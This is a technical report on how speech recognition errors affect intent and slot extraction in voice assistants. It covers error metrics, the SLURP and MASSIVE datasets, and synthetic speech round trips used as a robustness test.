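# Robustness of spoken language understanding to speech recognition errors, and synthetic speech round trips as a test

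## From speech to intents and slots

Spoken language understanding (SLU) is the task of turning a person's speech into a structured command that software can carry out. Voice assistants such as Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant depend on it. The usual design is a cascade, in which a recognizer (automatic speech recognition, ASR) turns the audio into text and a natural language understanding (NLU) component maps that text to a command. The NLU component receives only the recognizer's text, so a wrong word there can lead to a wrong action.

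*Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a test with background chatter. The recognizer transcribed "is it going to rain on monday" as "Is it going straight on Monday?", and the language model that interpreted this text returned a transport query instead of a weather query.

An NLU component is robust to recognition errors to the extent that its output stays correct when those errors change its input. Measuring this requires text containing recognition errors, which normally means recording people. A round trip is a cheaper method in which a text-to-speech (TTS) synthesizer reads written commands aloud and a recognizer transcribes the synthetic speech.

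### One command through a cascade

*SLURP* (Bastianelli, Vanzo and colleagues, 2020), a dataset of recorded assistant commands, uses the running example "Make a calendar entry for brunch on Saturday morning with Aaronson." The correct wording of an utterance is its reference text, and the recognizer's output from the audio is the transcript. The two are identical when the recognizer makes no errors.

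The NLU component then extracts three things from the transcript, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, define roughly as follows. The domain is the broad area of the request, here the calendar and not, say, music. The intent is the action the user asks for, which the system chooses from a fixed list. The slots are the details that the action needs, such as a time or a name, and the system copies their values from the user's words. For the brunch command the structured output looks like this:

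```
domain:  calendar
intent:  create_entry
slots:   event_name = brunch
         date       = saturday
         timeofday  = morning
         person     = aaronson
```

A typical NLU model finds slots by tagging the words of the transcript. A pretrained language model encodes the words, and a classifier gives each one a tag: B-person for the first word of a person slot, I-person for any further word of the same slot, and O for a word outside every slot. At the end of the sentence, the model also outputs a domain and an intent. The model copies slot values directly from the transcript, so if it receives "Aron's son" in place of "Aaronson", it can at best label "Aron's son" as a person and cannot recover the right name.

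In the last step, software converts the copied words into values it can use ("saturday" into a calendar date, "aaronson" into an entry in the contacts list) and writes the event to the calendar. If a required slot is empty, a simple system asks the user for it. Some systems also use the recognizer's confidence in its transcript. Jurafsky and Martin describe a scheme with three confidence thresholds. The system rejects the least certain utterances, asks "Is that correct?" about somewhat better ones, repeats its understanding in passing for better ones still, and acts on the rest without confirmation. This catches some recognition errors before they do harm, but the system still acts on a wrong transcript when the recognizer's confidence is high.

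Terminology varies between sources. Bastianelli and colleagues write "scenario" for domain and "entities" for slots, and they annotate the action separately from the scenario. FitzGerald, Hench and colleagues (2022) label the written commands in their *MASSIVE* dataset with single intents such as `alarm_set`, which combine scenario and action. They also treat NLU as one component of SLU, as this report does. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Intent Spoken Language Understanding*, call intent detection and slot filling SLU even when the input is already text.

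Unlike a cascade, a speech-aware language model takes audio as input and can write the structured command without first producing a transcript. The two may differ less in practice than their designs suggest, since *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) found that the models it tested behave like implicit cascades. One of them, Ultravox, behaved almost indistinguishably from an explicit cascade with a matched language model.

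### Counting wrong words

The standard measure of a recognizer is the word error rate (WER). To compute it, one aligns the transcript with the reference text using as few edits as possible and counts the substituted words $S$, the deleted words $D$ and the inserted words $I$. With $N$ words in the reference text,

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}.$$

Suppose the recognizer turns "Aaronson" into "Aron's son", the error Bastianelli and colleagues use as their example, and also drops the "a" near the start.

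| Reference | make | a | calendar | entry | for | brunch | on | saturday | morning | with | aaronson | – |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | make | – | calendar | entry | for | brunch | on | saturday | morning | with | aron's | son |
| Error | | D | | | | | | | | | S | I |

That makes one deletion, one substitution and one insertion over 11 reference words, so the WER is 3/11, or about 0.27. The missing "a" is harmless, while the mangled name may mean that nobody receives the invitation, but WER counts every error equally. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Automatic Speech Recognition*, note that researchers would generally like a measure that gives more weight to "Tuesday" than to "of", but have had trouble agreeing on one that works for every application.

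The alignment may not be unique. Pairing "aaronson" with "son" and counting "aron's" as the inserted word also gives a total of three errors. *A text-to-text Alignment Algorithm* (2025) gives a constructed five-word sentence with 11 different alignments, all with five errors. These ties don't change the WER, but they matter for identifying which word the recognizer confused with which.

WER can exceed 1 because it is divided by the number of words in the reference text, while a recognizer can insert any number of extra words. For example, MASSIVE contains the one-word command "stop". If the transcript reads "the top", there is one substitution and one insertion against a single reference word, so the WER is 2. Short commands are common in assistant data, so a few very high rates on single utterances are not unusual. The WER for a whole test set is normally the total number of errors divided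 by the total number of reference words, which keeps a one-word command from dominating the result.

Differences in spelling conventions can also count as errors when the recognizer got the words right. In the copy of MASSIVE on Hugging Face, a public repository of datasets and models, the English commands are in lower case with numbers written as words, as in "wake me up at nine am on friday". If a recognizer outputs "9am" instead of "nine am", the content is correct, but the difference counts as a substitution and a deletion. Evaluators therefore normalize both texts before counting errors. They remove fillers such as "um", use one form of contractions, and convert numbers, dates and times to a common format. In a running assistant, the NLU component receives the transcript in the recognizer's own format, so these differences can affect the output of the whole cascade.

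WER depends heavily on the speech. Jurafsky and Martin list rough figures from around 2023–24 of 1.4% for clean English audiobooks and 25.5% for dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. The WER for a command spoken across a kitchen is probably between the two.

### Counting wrong commands

WER measures errors in the transcript. Researchers mostly evaluate the command at the end of the cascade by intent accuracy, slot F1 and exact match. The four commands below illustrate these metrics. The slot errors in the brunch command come from Bastianelli and colleagues, and the rain command comes from Choi and colleagues. The alarm and music commands come from MASSIVE, but their outputs are invented.

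| Reference text | Correct output | Output of the cascade |
|---|---|---|
| make a calendar entry for brunch on saturday morning with aaronson | create_entry; event_name: brunch; date: saturday; timeofday: morning; person: aaronson | create_entry; event_name: brunch; date: saturday; date: morning; person: aron's son |
| wake me up at nine am on friday | alarm_set; time: nine am; date: friday | alarm_set; time: nine am; date: friday |
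| is it going to rain on monday | weather_query; weather_descriptor: rain; date: monday | transport_query; date: monday |
| play daft punk | play_music; artist_name: daft punk | play_music; music_genre: punk |

Intent accuracy is the share of commands with the correct intent. Only the rain command has the wrong intent, so the accuracy is 3/4, or 0.75.

Slots need a different kind of measure, because a command may have none or several, and a system can both miss slots and invent them. A predicted slot counts as correct only if its label and its value both match. The correct outputs contain nine slots in total, the cascade predicted eight, and five of those eight are correct: "brunch", "saturday", "nine am", "friday" and "monday". Precision, the correct share of the predicted slots, is 5/8. Recall, the share of the true slots that the system found, is 5/9. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision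 and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 5}{8 + 9} \approx 0.59.$$

This is the micro-averaged F1, which pools the counts over all commands and slot labels before dividing, so frequent labels such as "date" weigh more than rare ones. Computing F1 for each of the eight labels in the table and then averaging (macro-averaging) would give only about 0.36, because five of those labels have no correctly predicted slots.

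Exact match counts a command as correct only if the intent and every slot are correct. Wu and colleagues call this overall accuracy. Only the alarm command qualifies, so the score is 1/4, or 0.25. The measure is harsh, but it is often closest to what the user experiences. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a request for an appointment with Chris at 10:30 in Gates 104. The system extracts the right person and room but the time 11:30, so the appointment is an hour late even though two of the three slots are correct.

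The strict rule for slots has a drawback when the input is speech. "Aron's son" under the label "person" scores no better than a missing person slot, although the NLU component found the name and labelled it correctly. Bastianelli and colleagues designed a softer score, SLU-F1, which counts a predicted slot with the right label as a true positive, then adds the distance $d$ between the predicted and correct values to both the false positives and the false negatives. In the brunch command, "brunch", "saturday" and the person slot give three true positives. The wrong label on "morning" adds one false positive, and the missing "timeofday" slot adds one false negative. The command scores $3/(4+d)$, against 2/4 under the strict rule. If $d$ is the number of character edits (four) divided by the length of the longer string (ten), this is about 0.68. The full SLU-F1 pools the counts from a character-based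 distance like this one with those from a word-based distance, which penalises small misspellings much more heavily.

These scores fall below 100% even when the transcript is perfect. FitzGerald and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-R, a multilingual language model, on the written commands of MASSIVE. Averaged over the dataset's languages, the model reached 85.1% intent accuracy, 73.6% slot F1 and 63.7% exact match. Any study of recognition errors therefore has to separate their effect from the mistakes the NLU model makes on perfect text.

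### SLURP and MASSIVE

Much of the research on this problem uses two related datasets. For one of them, SLURP, crowd workers first wrote commands for a home robot in response to 200 prompts, such as how they would set an alarm, and annotators labelled each command with its scenario, action and entities. Participants then read the commands aloud from a tablet in rooms that matched a typical home or office. A microphone array recorded them at a distance, and some also wore a headset. A technician moved the array between parts of a session, and the organizers encouraged speakers to sit, stand, walk and sometimes face away from the array.

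SLURP contains about 72,000 recordings by 177 speakers, 58 hours in all, over 18 scenarios. The test portion has 13,078 recordings of 2,974 sentences. The recordings are somewhat easier than real use because the speakers were reading, so there is little of the hesitation and rephrasing of spontaneous requests. Bastianelli and colleagues also discarded recordings that their recognizer could not align with the text. The test recordings were still hard for recognizers, and Google's commercial service had a WER of 24.7% on them in May 2020.

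MASSIVE uses the text of SLURP without the audio. FitzGerald and colleagues at Amazon had professional translators adapt the English commands into 50 more languages, replacing details such as song titles with local equivalents where that made sense. The dataset has about a million commands across 18 domains, 60 intents and 55 slots. It keeps SLURP's division into training, development and test data, so its English test set has the same number of utterances as SLURP's, 2,974. A researcher can therefore test an NLU model on written commands from MASSIVE and then use SLURP's recordings of people saying them.

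Both datasets assign one intent to each command, which simplifies scoring but slightly overstates how well the systems perform. Wu and colleagues cite an internal Amazon dataset in which about 52% of utterances have several intents.

Few teams have a dataset like SLURP for their own product. Someone who adds a function to an assistant can write and label a few thousand example commands, and needs that text anyway to train the NLU model. Recording the same commands takes speakers, rooms, equipment and checking, all of which must be repeated for each new function or language. MASSIVE has labelled text in 51 languages and no audio, although later projects have recorded speech for some of them. Choi and colleagues give the cost of collecting speech with matching labels as a reason to adapt models on text alone. In *Exploring Fine-Tuning of Large Audio Language Models for Spoken Language Understanding*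 (2025), a model fine-tuned without any recordings reached 83.6% intent accuracy on SLURP, and using 2% of the speech data raised this to 85.7% under the better of two training schemes.

Teams can therefore train a usable system on text alone. Testing it is harder, because an NLU model can score well on typed commands when neither its training data nor its test set contains recognition errors. Kubis, Skórzewski and colleagues (2023), in *Back Transcription as a Method for Evaluating Robustness of Natural Language Understanding*, developed their version of the round trip for teams that have a labelled text dataset but no matching recordings.

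## How recognition errors change intents and slots

A recognition error can change the intent of a command, shift the boundary of a slot, or leave both intact and alter only the value that the NLU component copies. Which of these happens depends on which words are misrecognized and how much of the request can be inferred from the remaining words.

### Six kinds of error

In the table below, the "heat down" error comes from Choi and colleagues. The train ticket example comes from *Perceptually Better, Semantically Worse* (Fela and Mowlaee, 2026), which studies how noise suppression affects voice commands. The other four examples are invented.

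| Kind of error | Spoken command | Transcript | Intent | Slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound-alike word | heat down | feet down | wrong | wrong value |
| Lost function word | book a train from leeds | book a train leeds | correct | right value, probably the wrong label |
| Joined words | text ann at noon | text annette noon | correct | wrong boundary and value |
| Misspelt name | call siobhan | call shivon | correct | wrong value |
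| Wrong number | set a timer for fifteen minutes | set a timer for fifty minutes | correct | wrong value |
| Invented text | book me a train ticket | we're free to go | wrong | all lost |

Sound-alike words do the most harm in short commands. The language model that received "Feet down" returned the action "deactivate" and the object "feet", when the user wanted to decrease the heat. If "heat" had been misheard in "turn the heat down in the bedroom", the other words would still have pointed to a heating command. *ASR-GLUE* (Feng, Cai and colleagues, 2021) sorted the errors in transcripts of recorded sentences into four types and found that sound-alikes were the most common.

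Function words such as "a" and "from" are short and usually unstressed, so recognizers drop them easily. Most of these losses are harmless, but in the Leeds command "from" is the only word that marks the city as the place of departure. Without it, an NLU model may well label the city as the destination.

Speech has no reliable pauses between words, so a recognizer has to infer where each one ends, and it sometimes joins or splits them. "Ann at" sounds nearly the same as "Annette". If the recognizer joins the two words, the person slot is wrong and "noon" loses the "at" that marked it as a time, so the tagger may label "annette noon" as a full name. If the recognizer splits "Aaronson" into "Aron's son", the name needs two person tags instead of one. Feng and colleagues found that BERT, a pretrained language model, was more robust to run-together words than to the other error types. But they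 tested it on judging whether film reviews were positive, which doesn't depend on exact word boundaries.

When the recognizer misspells a name, the intent and slot boundary are still correct. Several spellings often match the sound of a name, and the audio doesn't show which one is in the user's contacts list. Software might still find a contact named Siobhan if it compares names by sound, but it won't if it compares letters.

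A wrong number is harder to catch than a wrong word like "feet". A thermostat can't adjust feet, so the software could at least reject that command. But if "fifteen minutes" is transcribed as "fifty minutes", the result is still a valid length for a timer, and nothing in the transcript suggests an error.

When a recognizer hallucinates, it replaces the whole command with invented text. In Fela and Mowlaee's test, the recognizer turned "What is the capital of Kazakhstan?" into "This is a caption for Justin." and "Recommend a movie for me." into "Thank you." These outputs are fluent, so they give the NLU component no sign of an error. The language model assigned them to catch-all intents for greetings and odd remarks. Such errors were systematic. Of the 562 commands that noise suppression changed from a correct intent to a wrong one, 48.4% ended up in those two intents.

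### Why slots break more easily

In four of the six examples, recognition errors change a slot but not the intent, because more words indicate the intent than the slot value. In "I would like to hear some rap music", the words "hear", "rap" and "music" all suggest a request to play music, so a recognizer could lose one or two of them without changing the intent. If it loses "rap", however, no other word supplies the genre.

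Results from a competition on Tunisian Arabic speech, described in *NADI 2026* (Sullivan, Talafha and colleagues, 2026), offer some support for this account. The two best intent systems transcribed the speech and classified the transcripts with TF-IDF, a method that scores terms by how often they occur in a text and how rare they are in other texts. TF-IDF ignores word order almost entirely, so it would be useless for copying out a slot value.

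A simple model gives a sense of the difference. Suppose that each word survives recognition with probability $p$, independently of the others. A slot value of $k$ words is correct only if all of them survive, while an intent with $m$ cue words, any one of which is enough, fails only if all of them are lost:

$$P(\text{value survives}) = p^k, \qquad P(\text{intent survives}) = 1 - (1-p)^m.$$

With $p = 0.89$, which corresponds to a WER of 11% if there are no insertions, a three-word value survives about 70% of the time ($0.89^3 \approx 0.70$), and longer values survive less often. If a command's slot values contain five words in total, all of them survive about 56% of the time. An intent with two cue words survives almost 99% of the time, and additional cues raise that further.

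The estimate for intents is too optimistic because wrong words can also suggest the wrong intent. When the recognizer replaced "to rain" with "straight", it removed the weather cue and added one for transport. The estimate for slots is inaccurate because real errors are not independent.

Names are harder to recognize than ordinary words because many are rare in the recognizer's training data and hard to predict from the rest of the sentence. Suppose a seven-word command contains five ordinary words, each recognized correctly with probability 0.95, and a two-word name, with a probability of 0.74 for each word. The average is still 0.89, but if errors in the two name words are independent, the full name is correct only 55% of the time, compared with the 79% that the uniform model predicts. In practice the two words tend to fail together, which raises the chance that both are correct, up to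 74% if they always fail together. Average WER is therefore a poor guide to how often names are recognized correctly.

Errors also cluster in difficult recordings. Bastianelli and colleagues ran two recognizers over their SLURP recordings, and at least one produced a perfect transcript for nearly 60% of the data. For about 73%, at least one transcript had every slot value correct, whether or not it had errors elsewhere. So roughly one recording in eight had no perfect transcript but had at least one with correct slot values.

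### Losses on recorded commands

Choi and colleagues measured both kinds of loss on all of SLURP's test recordings. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight language model, only on written commands, then gave it either the reference text or transcripts from Whisper large-v3, a widely used OpenAI recognizer. They also mixed background chatter into the recordings at several levels. At 0 dB, the chatter is as loud as the speaker.

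| Input to the language model | Intent accuracy (%) | Slot F1 (%) | SLU-F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference text | 91.2 | 83.9 | 86.0 |
| Transcripts, no added noise | 82.0 | 59.8 | 70.2 |
| Transcripts, chatter at 15 dB | 75.8 | 56.1 | 67.0 |
| Transcripts, chatter at 5 dB | 50.7 | 39.6 | 51.4 |
| Transcripts, chatter at 0 dB | 26.1 | 20.7 | 30.0 |

Without added noise, recognition errors lower intent accuracy by 9 points and slot F1 by 24 points. The more lenient SLU-F1 falls by only 16 points, so a good part of the slot loss comes from near misses like "Aron's son".

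The pattern changes in heavy noise. At 0 dB, intent accuracy and slot F1 both fall to about a third of their values on the original recordings. The independence model predicts a much wider gap, with most intents still correct after the slots are lost. Loud chatter probably makes the recognizer miss whole commands, so an intent with several cue words is lost as easily as a name.

Recognition errors also affect slots much less when the slot values come from a short list. Choi and colleagues ran the same test on Fluent Speech Commands, a smart-home dataset with only 248 different sentences. The 7B cascade got every command completely right from the reference text and 98.3% from transcripts of the original recordings. Part of the difference is that speakers recorded these commands close to the microphone. A model that has learned a handful of objects and rooms can also choose the nearest one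 when a word is misrecognized, which is more like classifying an intent than copying a name.

Fela and Mowlaee compared a stronger and a weaker recognizer on recorded speech, though only for intents. They took one recording of each sentence in SLURP's test set and had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial language model, assign each transcript one of 77 intents. They then counted how often adding noise to a recording changed the assigned intent. With background noise at 10 dB, 13.5% of the intents changed with Whisper large-v3 and 35.2% with wav2vec2, an older and weaker model.

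Only some of these changes reduce accuracy. In the Whisper test, 6.0% of the recordings went from a correct intent to a wrong one, 1.8% went the other way, and most of the other changes were from one wrong intent to another. The noise therefore lowered intent accuracy by about 4 percentage points. Adding an echo of another person's speech, at least as loud as the user's, did far more damage. The recognizer then often transcribed the other person, and 83.6% of the intents changed.

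For slots, the clearest comparison of a strong and a weak recognizer uses synthetic speech. In *MAC-SLU*, Peng, Cai and colleagues (2025) collected the text of real Chinese in-car commands and converted it to speech with a synthesizer. They fine-tuned a language model, Qwen3-8B, on the written commands and tested it on transcripts of the speech from two recognizers. Character error rate (CER), the usual measure for Chinese, is like WER but counts errors in characters instead of words.

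| Input to Qwen3-8B | CER (%) | Intent accuracy (%) | Slot F1 (%) | Both fully correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference text | 0 | 90.9 | 84.7 | 60.7 |
| Paraformer | 3.6 | 88.9 | 79.1 | 47.2 |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 10.4 | 82.4 | 70.6 | 35.5 |

Even with the better recognizer, which had a character error rate below 4%, the share of fully correct commands fell by more than 13 percentage points, while intent accuracy fell by only 2. These commands often contain several requests and many slots, so one small error is enough to make the whole output incorrect.

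Slots are harder than intents even without recognition errors, as Kuo, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *An Effective Spoken Language Understanding Approach Leveraging Query-Adaptive Intent Detection*. Their method, APEX, prompts a language model without fine-tuning it. It averages the training sentences for each intent into a single representation, selects the five intents closest to the new command, and puts five labelled examples from those intents into the prompt. On SLURP's reference text, Qwen3-4B with APEX chose the right intent for 86.9% of the commands but got the whole output right for only 56.6%. Among the least predictable 16% of commands, it got the whole output right for 39.2%.

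Kuo and colleagues also used transcripts from a strong recognizer, Whisper Large-v2, and a very small one, Whisper Tiny-en, but only to check whether the correct intent was among the candidates that APEX retrieved. For both recognizers, APEX retrieved the correct intent more often than ordinary retrieval of similar sentences did. Part of this advantage is built in, because APEX always proposes five different intents, whereas five similar sentences may all belong to the same one. The study didn't measure final intents or slots on the transcripts, so it doesn't show how much the weaker recognizer reduced their accuracy.

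The Tunisian competition, which had 989 test recordings, showed the widest gap. The best intent system was right 75.7% of the time, while the best slot system had an error rate of 94.2%. The slot error rate is counted like WER but over pairs of slot labels and values, and a single wrong character makes the whole pair wrong. Recognition is only part of the cause, because some test domains were absent from the development data, Tunisian Arabic has no standard spelling, and the winning slot system takes audio directly. When the organizers compared only the labels, that system's error rate was 59.5%.

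### Hesitations and self-corrections

Slips and restarts are rare in SLURP's read-aloud commands. Alderete, Hui and Mohan (2025), in *Evaluating ASR robustness to spontaneous speech errors*, tested a Whisper-based recognizer on 5,300 slips of the tongue from unscripted podcasts. They accepted a transcript if it contained either the word the speaker said or the one the speaker meant. By this standard the recognizer handled 83% of mispronounced words and 74% of wrong words. (The script that sorted the transcripts was itself about 85% accurate.)

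Transcribing the intended word and transcribing what the speaker actually said are both acceptable outcomes, but they have different effects on an assistant. The recognizer replaced 81% of mispronunciations with the intended word, which helps the user. It did the same for only 43% of wrong words and transcribed another 31% as spoken. When speakers corrected themselves, the share of unacceptable transcripts for wrong words rose by 13 points, perhaps because the recognizer then had two competing words to choose from. Even with a perfect transcript of "book it for Monday, Tuesday", the NLU component must still work out which day the user wants.

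Lee, Pyo and colleagues (2026) followed such errors through whole conversations using *SpokenUS*, a simulator that plays the user in spoken dialogues about tasks such as restaurant and hotel bookings. It hesitates, corrects itself, interrupts, and gives its details gradually. The voice agent it spoke to was a cascade of Whisper large-v3 and GPT-4.1-mini. WER was 10.68% on the simulator's fluent turns and 18.78% on its disfluent ones. In the independence model, that difference alone would reduce the chance that a three-word value survives recognition from about 70% to 54%.

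The researchers kept 84 dialogues in which the simulated user had stated every detail, and compared the agent's final record of the slots with the correct one. The agent's slot F1 was 73.8% when it read the user's words as text, and 24.3 points lower when it worked from transcripts of the speech. With two other language models in the same role, the drops were 16.3 and 20.1 points.

Lee and colleagues then looked at the dialogues in which the score had fallen by at least 20 points, and counted how many of them had lost each slot:

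| Slot | Share of these dialogues in which the agent lost it (%) |
|---|---|
| Name of the user | 80.0 |
| Restaurant booking: day, time, number of people | 47.3 each |
| Hotel booking: day | 40.0 |
| Hotel booking: length of stay, number of people | 38.2 each |

The ranking partly reflects how often each slot occurs, since a slot can only be lost in dialogues that contain it. Days and party sizes are on the list even though they are short, common words that a recognizer should handle well, and hesitation is a plausible cause. People hesitate more when they give precise details, so Lee and colleagues placed most of the hesitations in their training data close to slot values. This makes the simulator more realistic than fluent synthetic speech, but it also means that errors cluster on slots partly because of this design choice.

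When the researchers read the dialogues with large losses, they found that the agent tended to accept a mistaken value without asking the user to confirm it, and that the mistake usually persisted to the end of the conversation. A human booking clerk would normally read back an uncertain name or time. An error can do more damage in a dialogue than in a single command because each later step may build on it.

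### Equal error rates, unequal harm

Two sets of transcripts with the same WER can differ greatly in how many commands they ruin. One reason is how the errors are distributed over the commands. For example, a recognizer that gets 77 words wrong in 100 commands of seven words each has a WER of 11%. If each command has two slot words and the errors fall at random positions, no more than one to a command, they damage slots in about 22 commands and leave nearly all the intents intact. If the recognizer instead gets every word wrong in 11 commands and makes no errors in the other 89, those 11 lose both their intents and their slots. Fewer commands then have damaged slots, but more lose their intents.

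The other reason is that it matters which words are wrong. In *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks*, Shapira, Chazan and Cohen (2025) tested this by correcting chosen types of word in noisy transcripts of synthetic speech. Correcting all the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in transcripts with a WER of about 0.9 lowered the WER to about 0.4. GPT-4o-mini wrote much better summaries from the corrected transcripts than from uncorrected ones with a WER of 0.4. Correcting named entities gave the most improvement per corrected word in many of the tests.

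The ranking depends on the task, however. When the task was to classify an utterance as, for example, a question or a statement, repairing function words helped most models more than repairing nouns. Shapira and colleagues did not test slot filling, but the words that matter most probably also differ between intents and slots, since a verb like "cancel" can determine the intent but is rarely part of a slot value.

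In the SpokenUS experiments, the agent's slot F1 fell more with the simulated user whose speech had the lower WER. Lee and colleagues also had a general-purpose speech model, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, play the user. Measured against each user's own text, WER was 11.4% for SpokenUS and 15.1% for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, but slot F1 fell by 24.3 points with SpokenUS and only 3.7 points with Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. The comparison is imperfect because the WERs cover a somewhat different selection of dialogues from the slot scores, and the two simulated users said different things.

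### From BERT to large language models

Researchers studied these effects systematically before large language models took over the NLU step. For ASR-GLUE, Feng and colleagues had six American speakers record test sentences from six language tasks, such as judging sentiment or deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. They produced two noisier versions of each recording by adding room echo and background sounds. On the film reviews, their recognizer's WER rose from 18% at the lowest noise level to 35% at the highest. BERT's accuracy fell as WER rose, while people who listened to the same recordings were much less affected.

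The differences between speakers were as large as those between noise levels. At the lowest noise level, WER on the film reviews was 11.5% for one speaker and 38.4% for another, and BERT's accuracy for these two speakers differed by 27 to 32 points, depending on the noise level. Testing with a single voice can therefore be very misleading.

ASR-GLUE has no intent or slot task, and Feng and colleagues left out sentences with unusual names, addresses, abbreviations or amounts of money. Recognition errors easily corrupt slots that contain such words, so the benchmark probably understates the problem for assistants.

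Large language models tolerate some recognition errors when they summarize meetings. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, summaries did not become significantly worse until WER reached about 0.2, although this point varied between 0.07 and 0.3 depending on the model. Slot filling may be less tolerant, because a user usually states the time of an alarm only once, while a long meeting mentions its main topics many times.

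Fela and Mowlaee also conclude that language models absorb some of the recognition errors, because WER was higher than the share of changed intents in every condition they tested. This comparison is weak evidence because they measured WER against the reference text but intent changes against the transcript of the clean recording, so errors in the clean transcript count only towards WER. Their WER for Whisper on the clean recordings is also surprisingly high, at 50.7%. Capital letters and full stops in the transcripts may account for much of it.

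A larger language model doesn't solve the problem either. In Choi and colleagues' tests, the 3B version of Qwen2.5 reached a slot F1 of 59.6% on transcripts of the original recordings, almost the same as the 7B version's 59.8%. Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades*, found the same pattern with spoken questions in Korean. Their language models differed in overall ability, but recognition errors reduced their performance by similar amounts, and a single wrong character was sometimes enough to change a question's meaning. When they added a warning about possible errors to the prompt, the share of exactly correct answers, averaged over seven noise levels, changed by less than one point for two models and fell by 3.5 points for a third. The speech in this study was synthetic, but the difficulty also applies to recorded speech. If a user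 says "fifteen minutes" and the transcript reads "fifty minutes", a warning about possible errors doesn't recover the original number.

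## The synthetic speech round trip, step by step

Kubis and colleagues call their version of the round trip "back transcription". It compares what the NLU component extracts from each written command with what it extracts from the transcript of the synthesized speech. The synthesizer and the recognizer can each alter the words in several ways, and only some of these changes resemble what happens when a person speaks.

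### The procedure and its record

```
for each command in the labelled dataset:
    r = reference text                  (from the dataset)
    e = expected result                 (from the dataset's labels)
    audio = synthesizer(r)
    h = recognizer(audio)
    b = NLU(r)                          (result before the round trip)
    a = NLU(h)                          (result after the round trip)
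    store r, h, e, b, a
```

The table shows this record for one command. The command and its labels are invented, but all four changes in the transcript ("an" to "a", "email" to "mail", "amy" to "emmy", "ten" to "10") appear in Kubis and colleagues' error lists.

| Item | Content for this command |
|---|---|
| Reference text $r$ | send an email to amy about the meeting at ten |
| Transcript $h$ | send a mail to emmy about the meeting at 10 |
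| Expected result $e$ | send_email; person: amy; event_name: meeting; time: ten |
| Result before $b$ | send_email; person: amy; event_name: meeting; time: ten |
| Result after $a$ | send_email; person: emmy; event_name: meeting; time: 10 |

The intent is still correct, but the assistant would now look for a contact named Emmy. The time still means the same thing, although a strict string comparison counts "10" as wrong.

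If $h$ equals $r$, the round trip changed nothing, so the command provides no evidence about robustness. With Whisper as the recognizer, this happened for about 60% of the 2,974 test commands in MASSIVE. For the other commands, comparing $b$ with $e$ shows whether the NLU model interpreted the original text correctly. Kubis and colleagues' intent model was wrong on about 12% of the reference texts. Comparing $a$ with $b$ shows whether the result changed. The robustness scores combine these comparisons in different ways.

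Both texts go through the same NLU model, so if that model always gives the same output for the same input, any difference between $b$ and $a$ must come from the wording. The fine-tuned XLM-R classifiers in the 2023 experiments meet this condition, but a large language model that samples its answers may not. A team testing such a model would have to turn sampling off or run each text several times.

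The expected result needs no new labelling, because the round trip changes the words but not what the user wanted. However, slot datasets often store a tag for each word, and these tags no longer line up when the transcript has more or fewer words than the reference text. The comparison therefore has to use pairs of slot labels and values, as in the table.

### From written words to sounds

The first step in synthesis is to expand digits, abbreviations and symbols into words, and the right expansion depends on context. English speakers read "1508" differently as a year, a room number or a quantity. Shen, Pang and colleagues (2017), in *Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions*, trained the synthesizer Tacotron 2 only on spelled-out text, with "sixteen" in place of "16". Such a model needs separate software to expand digits before synthesis. This step matters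 little for the English commands in MASSIVE, which already have numbers as words, but a company's own test commands may well contain "7:30" or "£20".

Expansion is still a weak point in recent systems, at least outside the major languages. In *Complex-Text Robustness Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis for Low-Resource Multilingual Text-to-Speech*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three synthesizers read 960 texts in Thai, Vietnamese, Swahili and Indonesian, then transcribed the audio with Whisper large-v3. The average character error rate was 8.6% for ordinary short sentences and 23.4% for sentences with numbers and dates, even though numbers counted as correct whether written as digits or words. Long sentences without numbers or dates had an error rate of only 2.1%. These figures include the recognizer's mistakes, and English synthesizers probably handle numbers better.

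The next step is to convert letters into phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language. Of the two synthesizers Kubis and colleagues used, FastSpeech 2 receives phonemes from a separate conversion program, while Tacotron 2 takes letters as input and learns their pronunciation from recordings. English spelling makes both approaches unreliable for rare words, and especially for names. "Amy" and "Emmy" differ only in their first vowel, so a slightly wrong vowel in the synthetic speech is enough to produce the error in the example.

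Shen and colleagues found mispronunciations in 6 of 100 test sentences, and their listeners mentioned names as a particular difficulty. If a synthesizer mispronounces a name and the recognizer then transcribes it wrongly, the round trip records a failure that might not occur with a real user, who knows how to pronounce the names of friends. The glossary calls this a false alarm. The round trip can also miss failures, because the synthesizer gives a name one standard pronunciation while real users may pronounce it in several ways.

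### Two synthesizers with one vocoder

Both synthesizers next generate a mel spectrogram, which records the sound's energy in each of 80 frequency bands for each slice of about a hundredth of a second. The bands follow the sensitivity of human hearing, so they are narrower at low frequencies. A separate model, the vocoder, then turns the spectrogram into a waveform.

Tacotron 2 generates the spectrogram one slice, or frame, at a time. An encoder first converts the letters into vectors. For each frame, an attention mechanism assigns weights to these vectors, and the weights determine which part of the text the model is pronouncing. A decoder then predicts the frame from the weighted vectors and the previous frame. The decoder also estimates the probability that the sentence is over and stops when that probability exceeds 0.5. With a frame every 12.5 milliseconds, a three-second command takes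 240 steps.

Nothing forces the attention to move through the text at the right pace, so it can jump ahead or go back. Ren, Qin and colleagues (2019) describe skipped and repeated words as a common fault of step-by-step synthesizers in *FastSpeech*. Tacotron 2 reduces the problem by feeding the attention weights from earlier steps back into the attention mechanism, which encourages steady movement. Of Shen and colleagues' 100 sentences, one had skipped words and none had repeated words.

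*FastSpeech 2* (Ren, Hu and colleagues, 2020) instead fixes the timing in advance. The model is trained to predict how many frames each phoneme should last. It copies each phoneme's vector that many times, adds predicted values for pitch and loudness, and generates all frames of the spectrogram in parallel. Because each phoneme has its own place in the output, the model largely avoids skipping or repeating words.

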